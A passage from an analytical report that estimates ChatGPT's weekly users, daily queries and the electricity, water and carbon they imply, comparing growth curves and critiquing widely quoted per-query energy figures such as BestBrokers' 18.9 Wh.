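| October 2025 | 800 million | 5% | TNW |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 3% | TNW |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | 2% | CTV News |
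| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 10% | OpenAI |
| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | close to 0% | DoNews |

The date when ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users is uncertain. OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users" on 31 July 2026, but according to CTV News that figure also covered Codex, its programming tool, and ChatGPT Work, which connects to other applications. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* dates the milestone for ChatGPT alone to August, with reports ranging from the 6th to the middle of the month. A difference of a few weeks hardly affects an annual total, but it does affect a growth rate measured over so short a period. If ChatGPT reached a billion in mid-August, the rise to 1.2 billion took six weeks and the monthly rate was 13%, not 10%.

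On 2 November Fry said that weekly users had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in the past 60 days, but OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion on 29 September and was still reporting "over 1.2 billion" in early December. Either Fry's 60 days ended in September or the September figure was too high. In both cases, growth seems to have slowed by the end of the year.

### Queries per user

The number of queries a day is the number of weekly users, $U$, times the average number of queries each sends in a week, $v$, divided by seven:

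$$Q = \frac{U \times v}{7}$$

Growth in queries is therefore growth in users multiplied by growth in use per user. In December 2024, 300 million users sent 1 billion queries a day, or about 23 each per week. In July 2025, 700 million users sent 18 billion a week, or about 26 each. Users grew 2.3-fold and use per user grew 10%, so queries grew 2.6-fold. The 10% is sensitive to rounding. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT at almost 350 million weekly users by the end of November 2024. With that starting point, use per user was only 20 queries a week and rose nearly 30% by July.

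Other estimates put the average at eight queries a day, which is consistent with 26 a week if it covers only the people who open ChatGPT on a given day. At OpenAI's count of 2.6 billion queries a day, that would be about 325 million people, a little under half of the 700 million weekly users. Multiplying eight by the number of weekly users instead gives 5.6 billion queries a day, more than twice OpenAI's count.

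Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and tracked each group's use per person. People who signed up earlier send more messages, and use has grown within every group. The first group's use fell somewhat during 2023, began to climb again in late 2024, and by mid-2025 was higher than ever. The researchers attribute the growth to better models and to people slowly finding new uses for what the models could already do.

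More recent data show the same trend. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first weeks. OpenAI took a 0.1% sample of users whose accounts dated from mid-October 2025 to the start of May 2026, and compared each user's latest 28 days with their first 28. Compounded evenly over six months, the increase is 7% a month for someone who keeps using ChatGPT. OpenAI does not explain how it counts people who stop using it. If they are left out of the average, some of the 50% reflects which users stayed.

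The average across all users rises more slowly than that because new users keep joining, and they send fewer queries at first. It may fall after a surge in sign-ups. If a billion users send 26 queries a week each and 200 million newcomers send 13, the number of users has grown by 20% but the number of queries by only 10%. The rest of the growth comes over the following months if the newcomers stay and begin to send as many queries as everyone else. A projection that applies the growth rate of users to queries is therefore too high just after a surge and too low once the surge has passed.

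By the same arithmetic, 1.2 billion users in late 2026 would send roughly 4.4 billion queries a day at the July 2025 average of about 26 a week each. If use per user has risen by half since then, they send 6.6 billion. Fry's search-type queries, at about 2.7 billion, would make up 62% of the lower total and 41% of the higher one. Chatterji and colleagues classed only 24% of messages in mid-2025 as seeking information. ChatGPT may now search the web for many questions outside that class, such as health advice, but a rise from 24% to 62% would be large. The total is therefore more likely above 4.4 billion than below it, though no one outside the company can give a more exact figure.

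### What the counts leave out and what they count twice

All of OpenAI's detailed message data come from ChatGPT's individual plans (Free, Plus, Pro and, later, a cheaper plan called Go). They exclude the business, enterprise and education plans. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that its data therefore understate total use at work and in education.

Omitting business users probably leaves out a small share of queries. DoNews reports that OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, about 1% of its weekly users at the time. If each sent 30 queries a day, eight times the general average, they would add 270 million a day, about a tenth of the June 2025 count. That is still more than the gap between the published mid-2025 figures, so an estimate for all of ChatGPT should include some allowance for business use.

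Message counts are a poor measure of the computing that agent products use, because one instruction to an agent can set off a long chain of work. At the end of September 2026 ChatGPT Work and Codex had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is 3% of ChatGPT's users. Some of this work used to appear in the chat counts. Technical help fell from 12% of consumer messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming moved to coding agents and to software that calls OpenAI's models directly. ChatGPT's query count excludes these direct calls. OpenAI's count of business customers includes any organisation that pays for its models through the developer platform, so it cannot be used to estimate business use of the chatbot.

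A spoken conversation has no natural unit of one message either, and Fry put the weekly users of ChatGPT's voice features at 250 million.

OpenAI's user count can include the same person more than once. OpenAI identifies logged-in users by email address and logged-out users by a browser cookie, a small file that a website stores on a device. Somebody with two accounts therefore counts twice, as does a logged-out visitor who uses a phone and a laptop in the same week, or who clears their cookies and comes back. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledged this in a 2025 footnote, which social media posts cited on 4 December 2026 to question the figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that it is unclear when OpenAI began to include logged-out visitors in its public figures, and that nobody has shown deliberate manipulation. Altman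 described the 1.2 billion as "people" at the September conference, according to Rocha (2026) in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*.

Duplicates mostly cancel out in an energy projection. They inflate the number of users and so lower the average per user, but the product of the two is still the number of queries, which OpenAI counts directly. The projection can be wrong when the two factors come from different sources. Suppose a tenth of the 700 million users were duplicates, so that 630 million real people sent the 18 billion messages, about 28.6 each. An analyst who took that average from a survey of people and multiplied it by OpenAI's 700 million would get 20 billion messages, 11% too many. The projection can also be wrong if the share of duplicates changes over time. If logged-out visitors make up a larger share of the 1.2 billion than they did of the 700 million,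 the old average of 26 messages a week is too high for the new count.

Multiplying monthly users by the average number of queries per weekly user also overstates total queries, because a month's count includes more occasional users than a week's. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's app had reached 1 billion monthly users by June 2026. OpenAI had not yet announced 1 billion weekly users.

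### Four growth curves

With a starting volume settled, the analyst has to choose how it changes over the year. It is easiest to work by month. Let $Q_k$ be the average number of queries a day in month $k$ and $D_k$ the number of days in that month. The number of queries in the year is

$$N = \sum_{k=1}^{12} D_k\,Q_k$$

**Flat.** Every month equals January, so $Q_k = Q_1$ and

$$N = 365\,Q_1$$

**Constant percentage.** Queries grow by the same fraction $g$ every month. If all months had equal length, the sum would be a geometric series:

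$$Q_k = Q_1(1+g)^{k-1}, \qquad N \approx \frac{365}{12}\,Q_1\,\frac{(1+g)^{12}-1}{g}$$

**Decaying growth.** The growth rate itself shrinks. It starts at $g_1$ and each month keeps only a fraction $\delta$, between 0 and 1, of the previous month's rate:

$$Q_{k+1} = Q_k\left(1 + g_1\,\delta^{\,k-1}\right)$$

The annual sum has no short formula, so the analyst calculates each month separately and adds up the twelve results.

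**S-shaped.** Growth is fast at first and slows as the volume nears a ceiling $K$, for example because most of the people who want a chatbot already have one. The usual choice is the logistic curve, with $r$ setting the speed:

$$Q_k = \frac{K}{1 + a\,e^{-r(k-1)}}, \qquad a = \frac{K}{Q_1} - 1$$

$$N \approx \frac{365}{12}\cdot\frac{K}{r}\,\ln\frac{e^{11.5r}+a}{e^{-0.5r}+a}$$

The half-months in the last formula are there because $Q_1$ is January's average, which belongs to the middle of the month.

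The example service starts January at 700 million queries a day, the volume Jegham and colleagues assigned to GPT-4o. The table adds up the calendar months using their actual lengths. The short formula for constant growth gives 455 and 843 billion queries instead of 456 and 846 billion, because the later, busier months are longer than average.

| Growth assumption | Queries a day in December | Queries in the year |
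|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.70 billion | 256 billion |
| 10% a month | 2.00 billion | 456 billion |
| 20% a month | 5.20 billion | 846 billion |
| 20% at first, each month's rate four-fifths of the last | 1.66 billion | 469 billion |
| S-shaped, 20% at first, ceiling of 2 billion a day | 1.87 billion | 508 billion |
| S-shaped, 20% at first, ceiling of 4 billion a day | 2.87 billion | 634 billion |

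The last four rows all start with 20% growth from January to February, so a forecaster writing in February could not tell them apart, yet their annual totals range from 469 to 846 billion queries. With constant 20% growth, nearly half of the year's queries fall in October, November and December, the months furthest from any data. Growth that starts at 20% and then decays gives almost the same total as steady 10% growth, although the December volumes differ by a fifth.

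### How the endpoints set the rate

Analysts usually get the monthly rate from two published figures. If a count goes from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ months, the rate is

$$g = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/n} - 1$$

In April 2025, Altman suggested that one person in ten worldwide was using OpenAI's systems and that the user base had doubled in a few weeks, Fortune reported. One in ten is about 800 million people, 2.7 times the 300 million weekly users of December 2024. Over four months, that rise is 28% a month. But OpenAI first gave 800 million as a weekly count in October 2025, and over ten months the same rise is 10% a month. Starting from the example's 700 million queries a day, a year of growth at 28% a month gives about 1.4 trillion queries, while 10% a month gives 456 billion.

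The ten-month version is much better. Chatterji and colleagues found just over 700 million weekly users at the end of July 2025, so there cannot have been 800 million in April by the same measure. Altman may have been using another count, such as everyone who had ever tried the product.

The monthly growth rate is different for other periods in the same series. It is 19% from December 2024 to March 2025, which includes the craze for ChatGPT's new image generator. Search Engine Journal used the rise from 400 to 700 million between February and July 2025, which is about 12% a month. From July 2025 to July 2026, the rate is 3%.

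Even a well-measured growth rate can overstate query volume if it is extended too far. ChatGPT's query counts for June 2024 and June 2025, the most reliable pair in the series, give growth of 15.8% a month. Extending that rate another six months gives 6.3 billion queries a day by December 2025. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by then, if their number grew evenly between the October and February announcements. To reach 6.3 billion, each would have had to send 7.5 queries a day, twice the July rate. At the July rate, they would have sent about 3.1 billion a day.

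The lower path gives roughly 850 billion queries for calendar 2025, about 330 billion in the first half and 520 billion in the second. Outlook Business got a similar figure in July 2025 with a cruder, flat projection, which put ChatGPT on pace for nearly 900 billion prompts a year at 2.5 billion a day. A flat projection works tolerably well with a mid-year count, because a volume that rises fairly evenly is then near its annual average. Using the 1 billion a day of December 2024 would have given 365 billion, less than half of either figure.

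### The missed billion and the surge

OpenAI overestimated ChatGPT's growth. It aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and reached that number seven months late, according to TNW. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) gives the same target date. CTV News, citing US media, reports only that the company expected to reach the milestone earlier in 2026. From 700 million users at the end of July 2025, the end-of-year target required growth of 7.4% a month, but the actual rate was about 4%. TNW attributed the miss partly to competition and partly to size, since a service with a billion users has fewer people left to win.

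ChatGPT then added 200 million in about two months, twice as many as in the previous five months. All four curves do poorly, each in a different way.

Assuming a constant percentage growth rate gives the least accurate projection. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by 13% a month between December 2024 and July 2025. At that rate, it would have had 3 billion weekly users by July 2026, but it had 1 billion.

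Decaying growth fits the year after July 2025 very well. The monthly growth rate fell from 9% to 5%, 3% and 2%, much as the formula assumes. An analyst who used it in July 2026 would have expected about 1.04 billion users by the end of September, 13% below the actual figure, because the formula doesn't allow growth to speed up again.

The S-shaped curve looked even more convincing, but it failed more sharply because it fixes a ceiling. A logistic curve through three points six months apart (700 million users in July 2025, about 880 million at the end of January 2026, and 1 billion in July 2026) levels off at about 1.14 billion. ChatGPT passed that within two months. The slowdown that set the ceiling was real but temporary, and the user numbers up to July did not show that it would end. S-shaped curves still describe how most products spread in the long run, but the ceiling has to be based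 on something other than recent growth figures, such as a judgement about how many people could plausibly use a chatbot every week.

A flat projection is the most accurate for 2026, mainly because user growth was slow in the first half of the year. Projecting February's 900 million weekly users forward gives a figure 12% below ChatGPT's average for the year, which was about 1.03 billion. That average comes from joining the announced figures with straight lines and assuming no growth since September. At 26 queries per user per week, it gives about 1.4 trillion queries in 2026, or about 1.7 trillion if use per user was a quarter higher than in July 2025.

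A change in how OpenAI counts users could account for part of the surge of 200 million, which would raise the number of users without adding queries. OpenAI has not explained the surge, and it is unclear how it counts logged-out visitors.

Projections for 2027 depend heavily on how far the surge is assumed to continue. Fry described the growth as about 100 million users every 30 days. If the chatbot keeps adding users at that pace from September 2026, it will have 2.4 billion weekly users a year later. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, just under 10% a month, it will have 3.6 billion. If the count stays at OpenAI's early December figure, it will have 1.2 billion.

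## Which model answers, and how much work it does

ChatGPT answers some questions in two seconds and works on others for minutes, so no single test query gives the average energy that a projection needs. That average depends on how much energy each kind of query uses and how common each kind is. Outsiders have rough estimates of the energy and almost no data on how common each kind is.

### The weighted average

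Divide a year's queries into kinds, each a combination of model, length and reasoning effort. Reasoning effort is how much working the model writes out for itself before it answers. If kind $j$ makes up a fraction $s_j$ of all queries and uses $e_j$ watt-hours per query, the average is

$$\bar{e} = \sum_j s_j\,e_j, \qquad \sum_j s_j = 1$$

and the annual total is $\bar{e}$ times the number of queries. The annual formula with one per-query figure for each model needs the same step, because a model's figure is itself an average over its short and long queries.

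Two kinds are often enough for a rough calculation. Suppose a fraction $p$ of queries are heavy and use $k$ times as much energy as an ordinary query, which uses $e_0$. Then

$$\bar{e} = e_0\,\bigl[1 + p\,(k-1)\bigr]$$

If $k$ is 10, each percentage point of heavy queries adds 9% to the total, and the total doubles when they reach 11%.

An analyst also needs to know how query length and effort level overlap. Jegham and colleagues put o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, at 0.67 Wh for a short query at its standard setting and 3.0 Wh at high effort. For a medium-length query, the figures are 2.4 and 6.9 Wh. If 20% of queries are medium-length, the rest are short, and 10% run at high effort, the average depends on which queries run at high effort. It is 1.26 Wh if they are all short and 1.47 Wh, or 17% more, if they are all medium-length.

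A query's length is also a poor guide to how much work the model does. At high effort, o3-mini used less energy on the long query (5.4 Wh) than on the medium one, though the long query had ten times as much input text. This is probably because the amount of reasoning depends on how hard the question is, and a long document can come with an easy question.

OpenAI could calculate all these shares from its own records. It publishes data on ChatGPT use by topic and by country, but not on which model answered or how long it ran.

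### GPT-5 and automatic routing

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users picked a model from a menu. GPT-5 uses a router to send each query to a fast model or a slower "Thinking" model, and it adjusts the reasoning effort to the query's difficulty. OpenAI can therefore change the average energy per query by adjusting the router, even if the number of queries stays the same.

Jegham and colleagues estimated GPT-5's energy use from the speed of its answers, as they had for GPT-4o. They put a short query with minimal reasoning at 0.67 Wh. A medium query, with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, uses an estimated 2.33 Wh with minimal reasoning and 17.15 Wh with high reasoning. A long query with high reasoning uses an estimated 33.8 Wh.

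The assumptions for GPT-4o imply about 0.2 Wh per second of answering. If they also hold for GPT-5, 2.33 Wh corresponds to 11 seconds, 17.15 Wh to 84 seconds and 33.8 Wh to nearly three minutes. The first two figures come from medium tests with visible answers of the same length, so the extra 73 seconds would be mostly reasoning that the user does not read.

The high-reasoning estimates therefore depend on the assumption that each query takes up one eighth of a server for the whole time. If OpenAI runs its Thinking model in batches of sixteen, the saving that the researchers found for GPT-4o would reduce the estimate from 17.15 Wh to about 10 Wh. Response times also matter. The researchers estimate that a medium query to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, uses 24.6 Wh on DeepSeek's own servers and 4.3 Wh on Microsoft's Azure. The difference in PUE explains only 13% of that, and the researchers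 assume the same server power in both places, so nearly all the rest comes from response times. DeepSeek's slower answers might mean wasted energy or bigger batches.

Measurements suggest that figures above 10 Wh are realistic for hard questions. The ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 7.45 Wh per answer for DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues convert this to 20.9 Wh on the older H100 by multiplying by 2.8, the newer chip's speed advantage. That probably overstates the difference, because the B200 also draws more power. Using the 47% to 82% gain in speed per watt that they cite elsewhere gives 11 to 14 Wh.

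The table scales the GPT-5 estimates to annual totals at 2.5 billion queries a day, the last daily count OpenAI gave. It uses the 80/20 split between short and medium queries that Jegham and colleagues assumed for GPT-4o.

| Assumed mix | Average per query | Annual total |
|---|---|---|
| All short, minimal reasoning | 0.67 Wh | 0.6 TWh |
| 80% short and 20% medium, minimal reasoning | 1.00 Wh | 0.9 TWh |
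| The same, but one query in ten is medium with high reasoning | 2.62 Wh | 2.4 TWh |
| All medium, minimal reasoning | 2.33 Wh | 2.1 TWh |
| All medium, 10% with high reasoning | 3.81 Wh | 3.5 TWh |
| All medium, high reasoning | 17.15 Wh | 15.7 TWh |

The 3.81 Wh is a weighted average of 90% of queries at 2.33 Wh and 10% with high reasoning at 17.15 Wh. That 10% uses 45% of the electricity. The most demanding mix uses 26 times as much electricity as the least demanding, although every row uses the same model, method and number of queries.

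Later versions offer a wider choice of models. According to Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by an investment research firm, GPT-6 comes in tiers called Astra, Sol and Luna. In October 2026 GPT-6.1 Sol cost developers $10 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens, twenty times the prices of GPT-6 Luna. Prices include profit, so the ratio of energy use could be quite different. If Sol did use twenty times as much energy per query, moving one query in ten from Luna to Sol would nearly triple the average energy per query.

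### If one query in ten is long

Oviedo and colleagues made a similar calculation by simulating fully loaded servers. Median energy was 0.31 Wh for ordinary chat queries, which had a median answer of 300 tokens, and 3.91 Wh for long queries typical of reasoning models, which had a median answer of 5,000 tokens. That is about a 13-fold increase.

By their calculation, a billion ordinary queries a day take 0.73 GWh, including the factor of 1.31 for idle time and networking. If 10% of the queries are long, the total is 1.7 GWh. The two totals give the energy of an average long query:

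- 900 million ordinary queries × 0.73 Wh = 0.66 GWh
- 1.7 GWh − 0.66 GWh = 1.04 GWh for the long queries
- 1.04 GWh ÷ 100 million = about 10.4 Wh per long query, or 8 Wh without the factor of 1.31

The mean of 8 Wh is about twice the median of 3.91 Wh. Multiplying the two medians by the number of queries would therefore give 0.67 GWh a day, or 0.88 GWh after applying the factor of 1.31, which is about half of the researchers' total.

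At 2.5 billion queries a day, their two cases come to 0.67 and 1.55 TWh a year. The second is less than half the 3.5 TWh in the table for the case where a tenth of queries use high reasoning. Jegham and colleagues' estimates are higher for both heavy and ordinary queries, and in that row the ordinary queries all have 1,000-token answers.

The researchers assumed that 10% of queries get long answers to match data from OpenRouter, where reasoning models account for roughly half of all tokens. But if long answers have 5,000 tokens and ordinary ones 300, that 10% of queries produces 65% of the tokens. Long answers make up half of the tokens when they are 5.7% of queries, which brings the daily total to about 1.3 GWh, a rise of 75% instead of 133%. OpenRouter is also a weak guide to ChatGPT because its traffic comes largely from developers' software, not from people chatting.

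There is no public figure for the share of ChatGPT queries that use reasoning, so 10% is an assumption. A projection that uses it should also give the totals at 2% and 20%. With the Microsoft group's numbers, those are 0.9 and 2.7 GWh a day for a billion queries.

Efficiency improvements of 1.5 to 3 times, which the researchers call conservative, would cut the mixed total from 1.7 to 0.8 GWh a day, close to what ordinary chat alone uses without them. They also estimate that a model that can switch its reasoning off uses at least five times less energy per query than one that always reasons. With routing, GPT-5 uses less energy than it would if every query went to the Thinking model, but more than if every query went to the fast one.

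### Where 18.9 Wh comes from

The largest widely quoted totals for ChatGPT come from BestBrokers, a financial research platform. ScandAsia's *ChatGPT uses energy similar to half of Denmark's annual electricity consumption* reported a total of 17.23 TWh a year, published soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2. In March 2026 BestBrokers raised it to 22.15 TWh, and Electronics Media's *AI's Power Demand* reproduces that version with its method. Both totals use 18.9 Wh per query:

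- 2.5 billion queries a day × 365 × 18.9 Wh = about 17.2 TWh
- 900 million weekly users × 25 queries a week = 3.2 billion queries a day, or 1.17 trillion a year
- 1.17 trillion × 18.9 Wh = about 22.1 TWh

The 29% rise comes entirely from the higher query count, because BestBrokers kept the same estimate of energy per query after OpenAI moved to GPT-5.4.

BestBrokers credits the 18.9 Wh to the University of Rhode Island's AI lab, which produced the GPT-5 estimates above. The press first reported the lab's figure in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher*, which relays a report in The Guardian, gives an average of just over 18.35 Wh for a 1,000-token GPT-5 answer and a maximum of 40 Wh. Chang's *OpenAI's GPT-5 consumes over eight times the power of GPT-4, researchers estimate* repeats the 18.35 Wh. Neither article mentions 18.9 Wh,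 which is probably a later estimate of the same quantity, since the lab's online dashboard recalculates its estimates every day from new speed tests.

That quantity is the energy of one kind of query. Jegham and colleagues' paper gives 17.15 Wh for a medium query with high reasoning and 2.33 Wh with minimal reasoning. An average over different reasoning levels would fall between those two, so a figure of 18.35 or 18.9 Wh almost certainly refers to high reasoning. In the lab's method, the "average" is the mean of many simulated runs of the same test query, not of the queries ChatGPT's users typically send.

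Tom's Hardware also multiplied the lab's figure by 2.5 billion queries, but presented the result, 45 GWh a day, as an upper limit that assumed every request went through GPT-5. It warned that the estimate would be wrong if OpenAI used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are up to four times faster. BestBrokers used this upper limit as its central estimate, although its report, in a passage on reasoning models, describes the GPT-5 figure as "the maximum electricity consumption we used for our calculations".

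Applying 18.9 Wh to every query fails several simple tests:

- **Length.** The figure is for a 1,000-token answer. The average answer in a large collection of real conversations was about 270 tokens.
- **Time.** On the lab's own assumptions, 18.9 Wh corresponds to about 93 seconds of work. Most people do not wait a minute and a half for each reply.
- **OpenAI's own average.** Altman gave 0.34 Wh for the average query two months before GPT-5 came out. The average would have had to rise 56-fold.
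- **Range.** BestBrokers states that a medium-length GPT-5 prompt uses between 2 and 45 Wh. With its 1.17 trillion queries, the two ends give 2.3 and 53 TWh a year.

The report is also inconsistent in comparing ChatGPT with web search, giving a query's energy use as at least ten times that of a Google search in one place and over fifty times in another. *ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users handle billions of daily queries* (Panda, 2026) repeated the tenfold comparison next to the total of 22,150 GWh. Using Google's figure of 0.3 Wh per search, ten times is 3 Wh, so 1.17 trillion queries would use 3.5 TWh, less than a sixth of that total.

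The press coverage added two further confusions. The claim that GPT-5 uses 8.6 times as much energy as its predecessor comes from comparing 18.35 Wh with 2.12 Wh for "GPT-4". For a medium query, the lab's paper gives 6.9 Wh for GPT-4 and 1.2 Wh for GPT-4o, which would make GPT-5's use 2.6 times GPT-4's and 15 times GPT-4o's. Tom's Hardware also cites Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's environmental costs, as saying that reasoning can multiply the energy of an answer by five to ten, and adds that this could take a query beyond 40 Wh. But reasoning already accounts for the sevenfold increase from 2.33 to 17.15 Wh, so multiplying 18 Wh by Ren's factor would count it twice.

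BestBrokers' totals are therefore best read as estimates of how much electricity ChatGPT would use if every query were fairly long and needed heavy reasoning. The same research group's figures give 0.9 TWh for a mix of short and medium queries with minimal reasoning. OpenAI has published little to correct the impression. Its page for educators, updated in June 2026, ten months after GPT-5 came out, still gave the 0.3 Wh figure for GPT-4o.

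### Images, voice and video

All these figures are for text. Adam Fry of OpenAI said in an interview that users were generating about 1.5 billion images a week, or 214 million a day and 78 billion a year (summarised in Dellinger, 2026, *ChatGPT Claims to Have Achieved 20% of Google's Search Volume*). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) classes 7.8% of messages on individual plans as "multimedia", which covers analysing and finding media as well as making them. If ChatGPT handled 4.4 billion queries a day in late 2026, 7.8% of them would be 340 million, which is roughly compatible with 214 million images a day.

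Oviedo and colleagues exclude image and video generation from their estimates because those models run differently and use more energy. OpenAI has given no energy figure for a ChatGPT image, but an analyst can still compare possible values with the total for text. At 4.4 billion queries a day and Altman's 0.34 Wh, text would use about 550 GWh a year. Each watt-hour per image would add 78 GWh, or 14%, and at 7 Wh per image, images would use as much electricity as text. Altman's average may already include some images, in which case adding the full amount would count them twice.

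The same approach works for voice, which Fry said 250 million people use each week. Sacra notes that this figure includes dictation, where software turns speech into text and ChatGPT then answers an ordinary message. Each watt-hour that the average voice user consumes per week adds 13 GWh a year. Voice would raise the total by a tenth if the average voice user consumed about 4 Wh a week beyond their ordinary queries, as much as 12 text queries use.

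Fry gave no number for videos. A million videos a day would add a tenth to the total only if each took about 150 Wh, the same as 440 ordinary queries. Videos need far more computation than still images, so that figure is not absurd, but without a count of videos or a measurement of the energy each one uses, a projection can only list video as missing.

### Web searches

A query that makes ChatGPT search the web uses more energy than one it answers from memory, because the model has to read what it finds. Fry's comparison with Google gives an estimate of about 2.7 billion such queries a day, or 3.2 billion with the higher Google count that Dellinger uses. Dellinger suspects that most prompts other than requests for images and video now lead to a search.

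Jegham and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o allow a rough estimate of the cost of reading:

- Going from the short to the medium query adds 700 output tokens and 0.79 Wh, or about 1.1 Wh per thousand tokens written.
- At that rate, a query with 1,500 output tokens would take about 1.8 Wh.
- The long query, which has 1,500 output tokens and 10,000 input tokens, takes 2.875 Wh. The remaining 1.1 Wh is the cost of about 9,000 extra input tokens, or 0.12 Wh per thousand.

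Reading a token takes about a tenth of the energy of writing one. OpenAI's prices also suggest that reading takes less energy, since input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens.

If each search gave the model 5,000 tokens of web pages to read, the reading would take about 0.6 Wh, more than Altman's 0.34 Wh average for a whole query. At 2.7 billion searches a day, that comes to about 590 GWh a year, slightly more than the 550 GWh for all text. The real addition is probably smaller because Altman's average already includes the searches that ChatGPT ran in mid-2025. The 5,000-token figure is also a guess. Still, web search could add more to the total than images do, and projections rarely mention it.

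### Agent tasks

An agent carries out a task in many steps. At each step, the model reads the task so far, decides what to do, and may run a program or open a website. Oviedo and colleagues suggest treating an agent task as a series of queries and estimating its energy from all the tokens the model writes. They leave out the energy used to run the tools and manage long contexts, the accumulated text that the model has to reread.

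Rereading can account for most of a task's electricity use. If a task has 50 steps, and the model reads 40,000 tokens and writes 500 in each, it writes 25,000 tokens and reads 2 million. The writing takes about 20 Wh at the rate implied by the Microsoft group's long queries (3.91 Wh for 5,000 tokens), and the reading takes 240 Wh at 0.12 Wh per thousand tokens.

Operators avoid most of this by caching, or storing the results of earlier reading for reuse. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal price for cached input on GPT-6.1 Sol. If caching cuts energy use by the same proportion, reading takes 12 Wh and the whole task about 32 Wh, the same as 93 ordinary queries. Without caching, the task would take 260 Wh.

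At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million weekly users, up from Sacra's figure of 20 million for mid-August. If each user ran five such tasks a week, the agents would use about 290 GWh a year with caching, about half of the 550 GWh for ordinary text. Without caching, they would use about 2.4 TWh, more than four times as much as ordinary text. These users are about 3% of ChatGPT's total. The number and size of the tasks are invented for illustration, and OpenAI has published neither.

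Analysts also have to decide how much of this work belongs in ChatGPT's total. An earlier projection could reasonably leave out Codex because it was a separate product for programmers, but Fry has said that OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes. OpenAI also offers agents called Dots, which run on a cloud computer and can repeat a task on a schedule after the user leaves the conversation. A projection that counts messages would include only the message that set up the task, however many times the agent repeats it.

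## From electricity to water and carbon

Published factors for converting electricity into water and carbon vary more than estimates of the energy used by an ordinary text query. They range from about 1 to 10 litres of water and from 0.09 to 0.6 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Some of that spread reflects real differences between places, and the rest comes from what each source counts.

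### Cooling water and power-plant water

The water formula multiplies the electricity that reaches the computers by an on-site factor, $w_{\text{on}}$, and the electricity the whole building uses by an off-site factor, $w_{\text{off}}$. Operators call the on-site factor water usage effectiveness (WUE).

$w_{\text{on}}$ has a rough physical ceiling. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.68 kWh of heat, so a site that shed all its heat this way would need about 1.5 litres per kWh. Google reports 1.15 litres per kWh for the data centres that run its language models, about three quarters of the ceiling. Microsoft's Azure cloud uses 0.30 litres per kWh, so it probably sheds most of its heat without evaporation, by blowing outside air through the building or over sealed pipes.

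Off-site water use depends on which power plants supply the electricity. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water to condense the steam that drives their turbines, and the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to evaporation. Wind turbines and solar panels use very little water.

The on-site and off-site water rates combine into a single factor, $w_{\text{on}}/\text{PUE} + w_{\text{off}}$, which converts building electricity directly into litres. Jegham and colleagues' values give 3.41 litres per kWh for Azure, 3.30 for Amazon's cloud and 6.96 for DeepSeek's data centres in China. On-site cooling accounts for only 8% of the Azure figure, 5% of Amazon's and 14% of DeepSeek's, so a projection that counts only on-site cooling would miss most of the water.

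Outsiders can check on-site water use only where operators measure it. Fewer than a third of data-centre operators track their water usage effectiveness, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a paper on water-aware AI.

### Water withdrawn and water consumed

Google's data centres consume 80% of the water they withdraw and return the rest, so the choice between measuring withdrawal and consumption makes little difference on site. It matters much more at power plants, because many of them pass river water through once and return nearly all of it. The IEA's estimates for all data centres in 2023 include water used at power plants, so they show about ten times as much water withdrawn as consumed.

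*Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known forecast of AI's water use. It projected that AI worldwide would account for 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres (4.2 to 6.6 trillion litres) of water withdrawal in 2027, which it compared to half the annual withdrawal of the United Kingdom. The IEA put withdrawal for all data centres, AI or not, at 5.5 trillion litres in 2023, so the forecast has AI alone withdrawing about as much in 2027 as all data centres did four years earlier.

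Later writers often drop the word "withdrawal". *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, for example, repeats the range as AI's "water footprint". If AI consumes one litre for every ten it withdraws, as in the IEA's estimates, the forecast implies consumption of about 0.4 to 0.7 billion cubic metres. Comparing the water ChatGPT evaporates with the original range would then make its share look ten times too small.

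### Published water figures for one query

Published estimates of water use per query range from a quarter of a millilitre to a bottle. The table converts them to litres per kWh where the source gives both water and energy.

| Source | Water | Energy | Litres per kWh | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, median text query | 0.26 mL | 0.24 Wh | 1.1 | On-site cooling |
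| Altman, average ChatGPT query | 0.32 mL | 0.34 Wh | 0.95 | Not stated |
| Aczel and colleagues, text query | 4.2 mL | 0.42 Wh | 9.9 | Electricity generation, global average |
| Aczel and colleagues, one image | 29 mL | 2.9 Wh | 9.9 | Electricity generation, global average |
| Mistral AI, 400-token answer | 45 mL | Not published | Unknown | Life cycle, including server manufacture |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3 answer | 10–50 mL | – | – | On-site and off-site |

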